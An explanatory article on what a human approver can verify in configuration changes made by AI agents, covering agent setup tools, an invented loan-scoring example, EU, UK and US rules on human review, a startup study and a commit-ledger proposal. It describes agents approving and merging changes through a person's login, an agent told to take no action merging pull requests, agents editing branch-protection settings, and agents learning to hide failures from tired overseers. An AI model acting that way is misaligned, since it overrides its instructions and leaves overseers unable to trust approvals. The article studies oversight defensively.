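# What a human approver can verify in a configuration change made by an AI agent

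## Configuration changes, agents and approvers

A configuration change is an edit to the rules, weights, thresholds or settings that a running system reads, rather than to its program code. Organisations use configuration to decide everyday matters, such as who gets a loan without further questions or which complaints go straight to a specialist. People have long made these edits by hand, and AI agents now make them too. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, in this case tools that edit rules and settings.

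A person, called the approver, usually has to consent before the agent's change takes effect. Sign-off is the approver's recorded approval of the finished change. How much safety this adds depends on what the approver can find out about the change before signing off, which is difficult partly because of the nature of configuration.

### Configuration and code

In software that scores loan applications, the code looks up the applicant's details, adds up the points and compares the total with a threshold. The configuration sets the threshold and the number of points for each detail. A lender who wants to be stricter about missed payments can change a number in the configuration without changing the code.

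Google's chapter *Configuration Design and Best Practices* loosely defines configuration as "a human-computer interface for modifying system behavior". The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *configuration settings* as the parameters in hardware, software or firmware that affect what a system does or how secure it is. Both definitions are broad enough to include a loan threshold.

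The line between configuration and code is not always clear. Google notes that some systems use a programming language for their configuration, and a business rule with several nested conditions is effectively a small program. The two differ more in how organisations treat them. Programmers tend to change code in small increments, with reviews and tests along the way. Configuration is often kept where nobody tests it or can test it, though a single option may have a large effect. Google gives the example of a bad firewall rule that locks administrators out of their own system.

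Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, had two outages in late 2025 after configuration changes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company released new software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic and moving on to growing percentages of customers, with checks at every stage. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached the whole network within seconds. On 18 November, one such change led to about two hours and ten minutes of failures. On 5 December, another cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare has since completed work that it says would have prevented both outages.

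A badly chosen weight in a lending rule is harder to notice than a network outage because it produces no error message. The software keeps scoring applications and applicants keep getting letters, but some of the letters now give a different decision.

A one-line edit deserves attention because it can affect many letters. A clerk who misjudges a file gets one applicant wrong, while a mistaken weight in a scoring rule is applied automatically to every applicant who has the relevant fact. Suppose a lender receives 500 applications each working day, and half of the applicants have verified their income. Over twenty working days, one edit to the points for verified income alters 5,000 scores. Many of those applicants will still get the same outcome because their scores will stay on the same side of the threshold.

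### Rules, scores and workflows

The Business Rules Group, an association of practitioners, proposed in 1995 that a business rule is a statement that "defines or constrains some aspect of the business". A 2008 standard corrected this definition, according to BRCommunity's *What the Business Rules Group (BRG) Has to Say About Business Rules*. Under the standard, the rule is the meaning of the statement, so the same rule can appear in English and in Mandarin. The organisation must also be free to change or discard the rule, so a shop's refund limit is a business rule but the tax code is not.

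Here, "business rule" has the narrower meaning of a stated condition and outcome that an organisation's software applies to its cases. An example is "If a refund exceeds 500 euros, send it to a manager." The distinction between a rule's statement and its meaning still matters, because a tiny edit to the statement that approvers read can greatly change what the rule means for customers.

A scoring model is a rule that turns facts about a case into a number, which the software compares with thresholds. US lending regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describe a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. One common form can be worked out on paper. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in the examiners' manual of the FDIC, a US bank regulator, describes how the lender assigns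 points to items on the application form, such as length of employment or whether the applicant rents or owns a home, and adds them up. Each bank sets its own cut-off scores according to how much risk it wants to take.

Anyone can check such a model's score for a single applicant by adding up the points. Checking whether the points are well chosen requires data on all the applicants together. The FDIC notes that if people with a certain score turn out to be much riskier than the model suggested, the bank may end up with a sizeable portfolio of accounts that carry more credit risk than it expected.

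A workflow is a chain of automatic steps that starts when an event occurs, with rules that use data to determine the next step. At a lender, a new application might start a workflow that calculates the score and then, depending on the result, sends an offer, puts the file in a reviewer's queue or sends a refusal.

People who review changes to any of these usually look at a diff, which shows the text that someone added, removed or altered. Making a diff requires both the old and new versions, which is one reason to keep past versions of configuration. Google considers keeping them just as important for settings entered through a web page as for files. Software teams normally see the diff in a pull request, a proposed change to shared files that colleagues can read and comment on before anyone merges it. Many business systems have no pull requests and instead show a preview with a button that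 the reviewer presses to approve the change.

### What Salesforce shows an administrator

Salesforce sells software in which companies keep their customer records and automate the work around them. Administrators configure it in Setup, an area with more than 1,200 pages, according to Doroftei's hands-on test for the trade publication Salesforce Ben, *Setup With Agentforce Generally Available*. In May 2026 Salesforce ended the trial phase of an agent that does much of the manual work in Setup and released it generally (*Setup with Agentforce Is Now Generally Available*, 2026).

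The administrator types a request in ordinary language and the agent edits the configuration. Salesforce's *Get Started with Setup with Agentforce* lists the tasks the agent can do, which include creating and managing workflows (which Salesforce calls flows), sharing rules and permission sets (bundles of access rights that an administrator assigns to users). One sample request in Salesforce's *Get to Know Setup with Agentforce* is for a flow that copies an account's phone number to all related contacts when the account is updated. *Top 12 Salesforce Winter ’27 Features for Admins* (Marshall, 2026) describes additions to these tasks. For example, an administrator can ask the agent to add a list of related records to a page, and the agent asks for any missing details and then builds the list.

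Salesforce tells administrators that they remain in control. According to *Introducing Setup with Agentforce*, the agent always asks for confirmation before it acts and helps only with tasks that the person asking has permission to do, and an audit trail records every change. The company's training exercises show in more detail what this confirmation involves.

In Salesforce's *Create an Object and Flow*, a learner at a fictional beach resort asks an agent for a new type of record for equipment rentals. The agent proposes a data model, which the learner can expand and ask to change. The agent creates nothing until the learner clicks Confirm. In Salesforce's *Manage User Access*, the agent also waits for confirmation after presenting a draft permission set or a proposal to change the default access for marketing campaigns from public to private.

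For a flow, by contrast, the learner asks for a thank-you email to go out whenever a guest returns equipment, the agent restates the specification, and the learner clicks Confirm before the flow exists. The agent then "creates and deploys the flow", in Salesforce's words, and the learner opens it for a final review. Learners may ignore any errors they find there, since the exercise does not check for them. Doroftei had a similar experience, but the agent produced a draft rather than a deployed flow, in under 30 seconds. Doroftei points out in the built version that the agent had picked one of two possible ways to trigger the flow.

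A knowledgeable administrator can catch some mistakes in a preview. When Doroftei asked for a record type for locations, the agent proposed an unnecessary name field, and two contact fields where there should have been one. Both faults were visible in the draft, and an administrator can ask for a revised draft before confirming. Someone new to Salesforce might well have approved the draft as it was.

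In these exercises, though, the administrator sees the settings, and no step lists the records or people a change would affect. In another Salesforce exercise, a user named Colin cannot edit support cases. The administrator finds the permission set that gives Colin access to cases, tells the agent to add edit and delete rights, and clicks Confirm. Colin can now edit and delete cases, but so can anyone else with that permission set, and the walkthrough has no step for checking who they are before confirming.

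### Plans, single actions and finished changes

"Approval" in products like these can mean consent to quite different things.

Sometimes the approver approves a plan, which describes what the agent intends to do. The specification for the thank-you email is one example. The approver can judge whether the intention is right, but the agent will still make some choices after approval, such as exactly how to trigger the flow.

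Sometimes the approver consents to a single action in the middle of a task. Business Central, Microsoft's business-management software, works this way with its agents for supplier bills and sales orders. When a step needs attention, a person opens it, reviews the content, corrects it if necessary and selects Confirm, and the agent continues. One action is usually easy to understand, but the combined effect of forty may not be, and no single confirmation covers it.

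Sometimes the change is already complete when the approver consents to it. Google Cloud's *Edit a workflow* describes an example in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for companies. A person asks for a change to an existing workflow, such as a new condition that checks whether an email has attachments, and the AI applies the edit in the editor. The person reviews the result and can view a diff, run a simulation or undo the edit. If the workflow is already live, the new version replaces the old one when the person clicks Update.

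The boundaries are not sharp. Salesforce's draft permission set does not yet exist in the system when the administrator sees it, but if the preview shows every setting the agent will write, confirming it amounts to approving a finished change. A workable test is whether the agent has anything left to decide about the change once the person has consented. If it does, the person has approved a plan rather than a finished change.

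In theory, an approver is best placed to review a change once it is finished, because every choice has been made and can be inspected. The review is also demanding, because the approver made none of those choices, sees them all at once, and may be the last person to check them before the new rule is applied to real cases.

### An invented example: the lender's rule

Most scoring models in use are too large to check by hand, so the running example is a small invented one. A lender scores loan applications on four yes-or-no facts. An agent has proposed new point values for two of them.

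| Fact about the applicant | Current points | Proposed points |
|---|---|---|
| Account older than 24 months | 40 | 30 |
| No missed payment in a year | 30 | 30 |
| Verified income | 20 | 30 |
| Existing customer | 10 | 10 |

The lender approves applications that score 70 or more and declines those below 40. Scores from 40 to 69 go to manual review, where a staff member reads the file and decides. (The FDIC describes a similar grey area at banks that use two scores, for applicants who pass one cut-off and fail the other.) An applicant with a three-year-old account, verified income, a recent missed payment and no other dealings with the lender currently scores 60 and goes to review. Four yes-or-no facts allow sixteen combinations. The current rule approves five, sends six to review and declines five.

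The manual-review queue has grown too long. A manager asks the agent to cut it by a quarter without approving riskier applicants. The agent works on the rule, lowers the points for account age from 40 to 30, raises the points for verified income from 20 to 30, and hands the change back for approval with a short summary:

> Rebalanced two weights. Thresholds unchanged. Manual-review queue falls by 25%.

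The manager also has the diff. Like the summary, it shows that only two weights changed and that the cut-offs are still 70 and 40. The four facts are still worth 100 points in total. Neither the diff nor the summary lists the applicants whose outcomes would change, or any other workflows that use the same points.

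## The argument that sign-off gives oversight

The lender's manager now has a diff, a summary and a button. The button is there to keep a person in control of what the agent does, and it can only do that if six things hold:

1. A person with authority approves the exact version that takes effect.
2. That person has time to examine it.
3. They judge it independently of the agent.
4. What they see reveals what the new rule will do.
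5. They also see any effects elsewhere in the system, or there are none.
6. The agent's account of the change is true and complete.

According to this argument, sign-off stops harmful changes if all six conditions hold. Authority here includes the power to reject a change. Independent judgement requires knowledge as well as distance from the agent, since a manager who has never read a loan file has little basis for judging one.

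When one premise is false, sign-off may still catch some faults, because different faults get past an approver in different ways.

| Fault | Example at the lender | What the approver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in the text | The approval threshold becomes 7 instead of 70 | The right version, time and independent judgement |
| Unwanted outcome | Applicants who used to get a review now get a refusal | The right version, time, independent judgement and a view of what the rule does |
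| Side effect | Another workflow uses the same points to set credit limits | The right version, time, independent judgement and a view of effects elsewhere |
| False claim | The agent reports a 25% drop that it never measured | The right version, time, independent judgement and a true account, or a way to check it |
| Later swap | Someone edits the weights again after sign-off | A guarantee that only the approved version takes effect |

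The agent's account matters less when the approver can see the effects of the new rule directly. The lender's manager cannot see them, so the manager has to trust the 25% figure or work through applicants by hand.

Working through even one applicant can show the manager what the change does. One applicant might have a four-year-old account, a recent missed payment, unverified income and no other dealings with the lender. The current rule gives this applicant 40 points, so a staff member reads the file. The proposed rule gives 30 points, so the software sends a refusal. This shortens the queue without breaking the manager's instructions, which ruled out riskier approvals but not extra refusals. The manager can work this out from the table of points, but only by thinking to try that combination.

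### An approver who never reads

An approver could sign thirty of an agent's changes in a year without opening any of them, and all thirty could happen to be good. No customer would be harmed, the audit trail would be complete, and if something had gone wrong, everyone would have known who approved the change.

It would be odd to say that this person oversaw the agent, since they would have signed a disastrous change just as readily. An approver provides meaningful oversight if they would probably have found a harmful fault in the change and could have stopped it. This can be true for some kinds of fault but not others. The lender's manager would very likely notice a threshold of 7, but might well miss the applicant with the old account.

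The audit trail records who approved each change. After an accident, investigators can use it to find out which change took effect and when, and which version to restore. It also identifies someone to blame, and the prospect of blame may persuade some approvers to read more carefully. But an organisation can have an audit trail and a named approver without anyone ever looking at a change, and neither helps applicants who have already been refused because of a bad rule.

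A good track record is also weak evidence of oversight. Suppose 2% of the agent's changes are harmful. Someone who signs thirty changes a year without reading them has about a 55% chance of approving no harmful ones that year. A careful approver who received the same thirty harmless changes would have the same record. To tell the two apart, someone has to see how each handles a harmful change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the overseer catches them.

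### Tests in law and regulation

Lawmakers and regulators also have to tell a real check from a nominal one, and they have drawn the line in different places.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a category for sensitive uses and certain regulated products. In the text current on 27 July 2026, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, the Article also generally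 requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Most of Article 14 is about making oversight possible, so a well-designed system could satisfy it and still be used by an approver who presses Confirm without reading.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for the sensitive uses listed in the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU product legislation, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A system for a listed use that is on the market before December 2027 comes under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A lender might have to ask whether new weights count as a substantial modification, and whether a points table that anyone can work out on paper is an AI system, even if an AI agent wrote it.

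Article 22 of the GDPR, the data protection law that the EU adopted in 2016, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Because of the word "solely", an organisation that can point to a human in the process can argue that the right does not apply.

The UK inherited this article but has since replaced it with rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). They allow more automation than before, with tighter limits for sensitive data. An organisation that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person and let them put their case, contest the decision and have a human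 intervene.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says that for human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to alter the decision. The review has to happen for every such decision, before the organisation applies it to the person. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

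The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The approver who signed thirty changes unread had that opportunity each time, so their presence would be enough under this test but not under the ICO's criteria.

California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They cover technology that a business uses to make significant decisions "without human involvement". The definition of human involvement, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), requires the reviewer to understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside any other relevant information, and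 be able to make or overturn the decision on that basis.

A Californian business can therefore take a system outside these rules by adding a reviewer who meets all three conditions, which gives it a reason to overstate how well its reviewers meet them. Colorado's law starts on the same day and covers technology that makes, guides or assists an important decision (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The test in Colorado is whether the output materially influences the decision, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system outside the law.

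US bank regulators focus on the model rather than the individual decision. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes "effective challenge", a critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Banks generally validate a model before first using it, then compare its outputs with actual outcomes. Sound practice also includes examining how models depend on one another, which none of the tests for individual decisions covers.

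Effective challenge comes closest to what the six premises require of the lender's manager, but the guidance is not enforceable and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a points table might count as a model if its weights came from statistics on past loans, but not if a manager chose them using their own judgment. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it could cover a bank's scoring model but not the agent that rewrites it. The regulators still expect the bank to choose suitable controls for such tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

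These tests differ on training, timing and independence, but under all of them the human has some power to change the outcome. That power is easy to grant formally, but using it may leave the approver worse off. It would for the lender's manager, who asked for a shorter queue and will still have a long one after refusing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer should not benefit from approving the output. Auditors have similar rules on separating duties.

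The approver also has to be able to refuse a change before the agent deploys it. In the Salesforce exercise with the thank-you email, the final review came after the agent had deployed the flow, so the learner could only undo it.

### One approval, thousands of decisions

The European, UK and state rules are mostly about people who can step in when a system produces an individual result. The lender's manager approves a rule without seeing any applicants. At 500 applications per working day, the software applies that rule to 10,000 people in twenty working days. Could the one approval count as human involvement in all 10,000 decisions?

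There is a reasonable case that sign-off could give oversight. In an example from the ICO's draft, a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and software then accepts or rejects each card. The ICO regards the decision as the human's because the software only applies a simple rule that a person has set. The lender's rule is not much more complicated, and the outcome for each of its sixteen combinations is fixed once the manager signs. Reviewing those sixteen outcomes for an hour might protect applicants better than glancing at 10,000 individual files.

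The same draft contains most of the case against this argument. According to the ICO, designing or building an automated system does not count as meaningful human involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a real person. The draft describes a lettings platform whose software evaluates people's letting history and payment behaviour and allows or prevents a lease. The ICO treats that as a decision by the system, since it involves a judgement about how risky someone is. A credit score involves a similar judgement, and the draft lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among its examples of significant effects.

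The stricter view also has a practical reason behind it. Someone who approves a rule cannot know that a particular applicant missed a payment while in hospital, but a person reading that applicant's file might find out and could make an exception.

The case against counting the approval is stronger, at least for decisions as serious as refusing a loan. The manager's signature does not involve a human in each refusal, but it can still be meaningful oversight of the rule. That oversight is also useful, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time may never notice that a weight is wrong for every applicant. Even the payment-card comparison requires a person to have set the rule, and it is hard to say that a person did if the agent chose the weights and the manager signed without reading them.

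At present a staff member reads the file of the applicant with the four-year-old account and decides. Under the proposed rule nobody would, so if the lender were in the UK, the manager's approval would oblige it to give such applicants the safeguards for automated decisions. The manager could not learn this from the diff or the summary. The lender could accept the change and provide the safeguards, or redesign the process so that a person is properly involved. Chambers describes the same choice for UK employers that use AI in recruitment.

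California separately requires a risk assessment of the processing as a whole. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that a business must update its assessment as soon as feasible after a material change, and within 45 calendar days. If new weights counted as a material change, the lender's software could decide more than 15,000 applications before the update was due. An assessment on that schedule may find a bad rule, but it cannot replace a check before the rule takes effect.

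### Whether approving wears people out

None of these tests accounts for a suitable person becoming unsuitable after appointment. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this happens because overseeing agents erodes the abilities that overseers need.

They first argue that overseeing an agent is difficult. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while also judging the agent's steps, often from plans, tool calls and explanations that arrive faster than they can read them. Repeated approvals tire them. They also get less practice at the task itself, so their skill and grasp of the situation fade. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine does more of the work.

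Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and may treat an approval as a sign of success. But a tired overseer approves a confident, fluent summary more readily than an alert overseer would. If developers train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim and summaries that discourage questions, which makes careless approval even more likely. An agent that can predict which parts its overseer will not inspect could also learn to leave its failures in those parts.

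Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say that explanations can be wrong or can bias the reader, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. A third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this requires, and that training on people's preferences will not produce well-aligned AI if those people approve carelessly.

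It is uncertain how far this applies to configuration changes. The paper is a position paper, and much of the evidence on agents that it cites comes from programmers, with other findings from chatbot users and people writing essays. Somebody who approves one rule change a week has a different job from a programmer who answers permission requests all afternoon. The lender's approvals can also teach the agent to write reassuring summaries only if they reach the company that trains it. Even if they don't, the manager may still forget how to set weights.

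One argument for human approval is that a finished change, unlike an agent in the middle of a task, stays the same while someone reviews it. The approver can leave it until the morning, ask a colleague or try a few applicants by hand. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend something similar, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all of it as a diff. They would add automatic checks for whatever needs no judgement, and a second reviewer for consequential actions.

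Approvers also know things that are not in the system. Perhaps the lender has just promised its long-standing customers that a person will read every application. Running the new rule on old applications would not reveal the conflict, but a manager who remembered the promise could refuse the change.

An approver also doesn't have to catch everything to be useful. If an agent makes ten harmful changes in a year and the approver stops three, seven get through instead of ten. But this defence fails if the lender relies on the sign-off and drops an automatic test that would have stopped six, because the test alone would have let only four through.

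## Whether a person approved the version that was installed

Suppose an auditor asks the lender who approved the new points for account age and income. The audit trail shows the manager's name, the word "approved" and a time. But the entry could look the same if the agent had pressed the button while signed in as the manager, or had changed a weight again after the manager pressed it. In either case the first premise fails, because no person with authority approved the exact version that took effect.

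### Separation of duties and SOC 2

Organisations have long split sensitive tasks between people, a practice called separation of duties. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* describes it as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, the person who authorises a pay cheque should not also be able to prepare it. Under a stricter version, the two-person rule, any authorised user can take the first step of an operation, but a different authorised user has to take the second.

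Software usually enforces two-person rules by checking that two different accounts took part. If an agent can use the manager's account, the check can pass without two people taking part.

Companies that handle other firms' data often have to show customers that they control changes properly. One way is a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the company's controls against the *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) from the AICPA, the US professional body for accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Under CC8.1, the criterion for managing changes, a company should authorise, test and approve "changes to infrastructure, data, software, and procedures", among other steps (quoted in Kirkpatrick, *SOC 2 Academy*, 2019). That list would easily cover a change to a lender's points table.

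CC8.1 does not require a second person. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* notes that the AICPA's revised 2022 guidance stresses that nobody should approve or test their own work. However, the guidance offers considerations rather than criteria (AAFCPAs, 2023), so each company decides what evidence to offer. SLSA's *Source*, a specification for securing software, is stricter at Level 4, where it requires two trusted persons to review every change to a protected branch. A branch is a separate line of versions of the same files, and a protected branch accepts only changes that meet set conditions.

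### What an approval record holds

Many software teams keep their approvals on GitHub, a platform for sharing and reviewing files. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* shows that a review record mainly holds the account that submitted the review, the review's state (such as "approved" or "changes requested"), the time, and the revision it refers to, which is one exact version of the files with its own identifier. The reviewer can add free text, but the record has no field for what the reviewer examined or whether a person or a program was using the account.

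*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four AI coding tools with the contract terms of seven providers. Several providers make the customer responsible for checking what the agent produces, but Farrag and Saber found no documented record that would show a customer had done so. GitHub's audit log records an approval and a comment-only review as the same kind of event, which it keeps for 180 days. Farrag and Saber studied documents rather than teams, so their findings are about what records can show, not how carefully people review.

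Sometimes the approver is openly an agent. Cursor, one of the four tools, can rate the risk of a pull request and approve it if the risk is below a limit the customer has set. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot, GitHub's own AI tool, can submit approvals that count towards the number a team requires. Administrators have to turn this on and can restrict it to certain files. Requiring one approval therefore guarantees a person's involvement only if the team reserves approval for people.

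### Seventy-one approvals at a startup

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines what happened when agents acted through people's accounts. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software extracts figures from borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for analysts. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. As evidence for CC8.1, it had chosen a rule requiring each change to the main branch or the live product to pass an automatic test and be approved by someone other than its author.

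The engineering team consisted of Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. Some sessions wrote changes, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged the results. The agents had no accounts of their own and did all of this through Manji's GitHub account, as intended.

The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji linked 657 of them to agents, through explicit markers or by inference from the account that opened them. To find out who had approved or merged a pull request, Manji searched the saved transcripts of agent sessions for those actions and matched them to events on GitHub. The transcripts went back only to 14 September, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. A hand check of 15 approval matches and 15 merge matches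 confirmed all but one.

Manji also tested every merge against a property with two parts:

- Before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the exact revision that was merged. This had to be the reviewer's latest review, and nobody had dismissed it.
- The latest run of the required test on that same revision had started, finished and passed before the merge.

GitHub was supposed to enforce both parts on protected branches. Manji recalculated them from the underlying records, which could reveal merges that the enforcement had missed. The results exclude 63 merges by a bot that updates third-party components.

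| Period in 2026 | Merges | Exact revision approved first | Required test passed first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| 3 to 16 October, main branch | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| 3 to 16 October, other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first period, administrators could merge without approval, and usually did. The following week, the team followed the rule except for emergency security work. From 3 October, enforcement stayed on, and all 263 merges into the main branch met both conditions.

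For 192 of the merges, the valid approval came from an engineer's account. The other 71, or 27%, relied only on an approval from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted every one of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried markers of an agent's work. On GitHub, these 57 looked as though one person had checked another's work, and an auditor who saw only the result above might reasonably conclude that a second person had approved every change.

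Manji says it is unknown who made the decision behind each of the 71 approvals. Some passed on a decision that Manji had made, while others came from sessions that Manji had told to review the change critically and decide, and nobody recorded which were which. The count therefore doesn't prove that a human decision was missing in all 71 cases. Manji also had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so the other 192 can't be taken as proof of human review.

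The engineers' answers to a short survey help explain what their approvals meant. One engineer rated their agreement 3 out of 5, and the other 4, when asked whether they had read and understood every changed line in agent-built pull requests. The first engineer used review agents to read the diff, run tests and draft the review, then checked the findings and decided what to post. Neither was confident of knowing whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a given pull request. Both said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. In one case, the first engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automatic run had passed.

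The survey had two respondents, and their manager asked the questions, so it can only illustrate how such reviews work. The wider study covers one small company, and Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper, so it can't establish how common the problem is. However, the study does show that a gate can work exactly as designed and still accept approvals that nobody can trace to a person's decision. The same could happen with business rules wherever an agent works under a person's login.

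### Old approvals, false passes and unmet conditions

Even when the right person approves a change, the approval may be for an earlier version. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals at Bashi AI because the pull requests had changed after they were approved. Reviewers nearly always approved the new version before the merge. Outside the protected branches, however, an agent merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds, and six of them had approvals only for earlier revisions. Their tests had not started when the agent merged them, though they later passed.

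The merges broke no rule, because the company had decided to check only the combined change before it entered the main branch, and an engineer approved that version. But the six old approvals still appear as approvals in GitHub's records, so anyone who counts approvals without comparing revisions will include them.

Evidence about tests can be wrong in a similar way. On 1 October a script wrongly recorded that four merges had passed the required test. It had read a general status for each pull request instead of that test's result. Three of the changes had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the changes may not have been at fault. An approver who relied on the script's report would still have been misinformed.

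Approvers can also attach conditions that the software doesn't enforce. Just after the study period, one engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that someone fixed a figure that would otherwise be accepted as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. At the lender, a manager might write "approved, as long as nobody loses a manual review". If the system checks only for the word "approved", it installs the new weights, and applicants who would have had a manual review are refused.

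### Tying an approval to a person and a version

The lender could start by giving the agent its own account, so that the agent's actions no longer appear under the manager's name. This alone would not stop the agent from approving changes. On GitHub, for example, an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews.

The lender would therefore need to reserve approval rights for people. Manji suggests listing only people as owners and requiring approval from one of them. Agents could still comment and recommend. The lender would also have to keep the agent from using the manager's login, and only people should be able to change the approval rule. At Bashi AI, agents had made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. Written instructions are a poor substitute for these limits. In August, an agent told to research and take no action merged two pull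 requests.

Next, the approval has to apply to one exact revision. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a setting that dismisses an approval when the diff changes. Another setting requires someone other than the person who made the latest change to approve it, but does not dismiss earlier approvals. GitHub recommends dismissing them if a team worries that people could slip unapproved content into an approved pull request. Both settings are optional, and by default administrators are exempt from the restrictions on a protected branch. For the lender, this step would cancel the approval if someone changed the points for verified income from 30 to 25 after sign-off.

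Finally, if the manager's approval depends on a correction, the manager should record a refusal. On GitHub, this means choosing "request changes" and approving only after someone has made the correction. If the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with permission to edit the files can dismiss the refusal. A team can restrict that power to particular people, which matters if an agent has editing rights.

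There is little evidence yet on how well these steps work together. During the study, the company had only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist in place, which was making the merge tools read the result of the specific required test. Strict version control also creates extra approvals. One engineer said that approving again after an update that left the diff unchanged took "close to zero effort", so some of these approvals may involve very little thought.

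### The Guarded Commits proposal

Before agents, the person who approved a merge on GitHub was typically the person whose login carried it out. Now a person may review a change in one place while an agent holds the login that can install it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking that login from the agent and giving it to a separate program, the commit adapter. The agent can ask the adapter to act, but the adapter first checks for a valid decision in a ledger, a record where the system can add entries but can't change old ones.

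Each entry includes a snapshot of the evidence that the approver saw, along with the approver's identity and credentials. The adapter goes ahead only if four conditions hold:

1. The workflow actually passed through the required approval step on its way to the action.
2. The decision was made under the policy version and the state of the ledger that the system fixed at the start.
3. The item about to take effect is identical to the approved one. The adapter checks this with a hash, a short code calculated from the content that changes if the content does. If the approver edited the item, the entry covers the original, the edit and the result.
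4. Any reuse of an earlier decision, or any automatic rule that replaces a human decision, passes its own checks and produces a new entry.

At the lender, the evidence might be the old and new points tables and a list of affected applicants. The manager's approval would be tied to that evidence and to the hash of the new table. If the agent then altered a weight, the hash would no longer match and the adapter would refuse to install the table. An investigator could later see whatever evidence the snapshot contained, but the ledger would not include other figures that a colleague had shown the manager on a different screen.

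Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of this design. Their checker correctly sorted all 999 artificial workflow plans, rejecting those with a missing, unsuitable or incomplete approval step. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. The hashes matched in every case where the source data included the approved item.

The translation data showed that skipping approvals can be risky. One rule let short, apparently low-risk passages through without review if they passed automatic checks. The original human decision had been different in roughly 63% of the extra cases the rule let through. The ledger made it possible to trace those disagreements to the rule, though they do not prove that the human was right.

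The tests leave important parts of the design unproved. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare the design with an approval system in use. The past cases contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers invented some to test that check. They also assume that the agent cannot reach the adapter's login, and leave each organisation to ensure this. Many coding agents can reach the user's own logins. An agent that could sign in as the approver might supply a valid-looking approval itself, so the design would have settled who decided the 71 approvals at Bashi AI only if the agents had also been unable to reach Manji's login.

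If these protections work, an organisation can establish which person approved which version, and perhaps what evidence was on the screen, but not whether that person understood the change. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) similarly argues that approving a pull request is not the same as controlling it. The lender's manager could sign in personally, approve exactly the table that takes effect, and still not realise that the applicant with the four-year-old account will now be refused.

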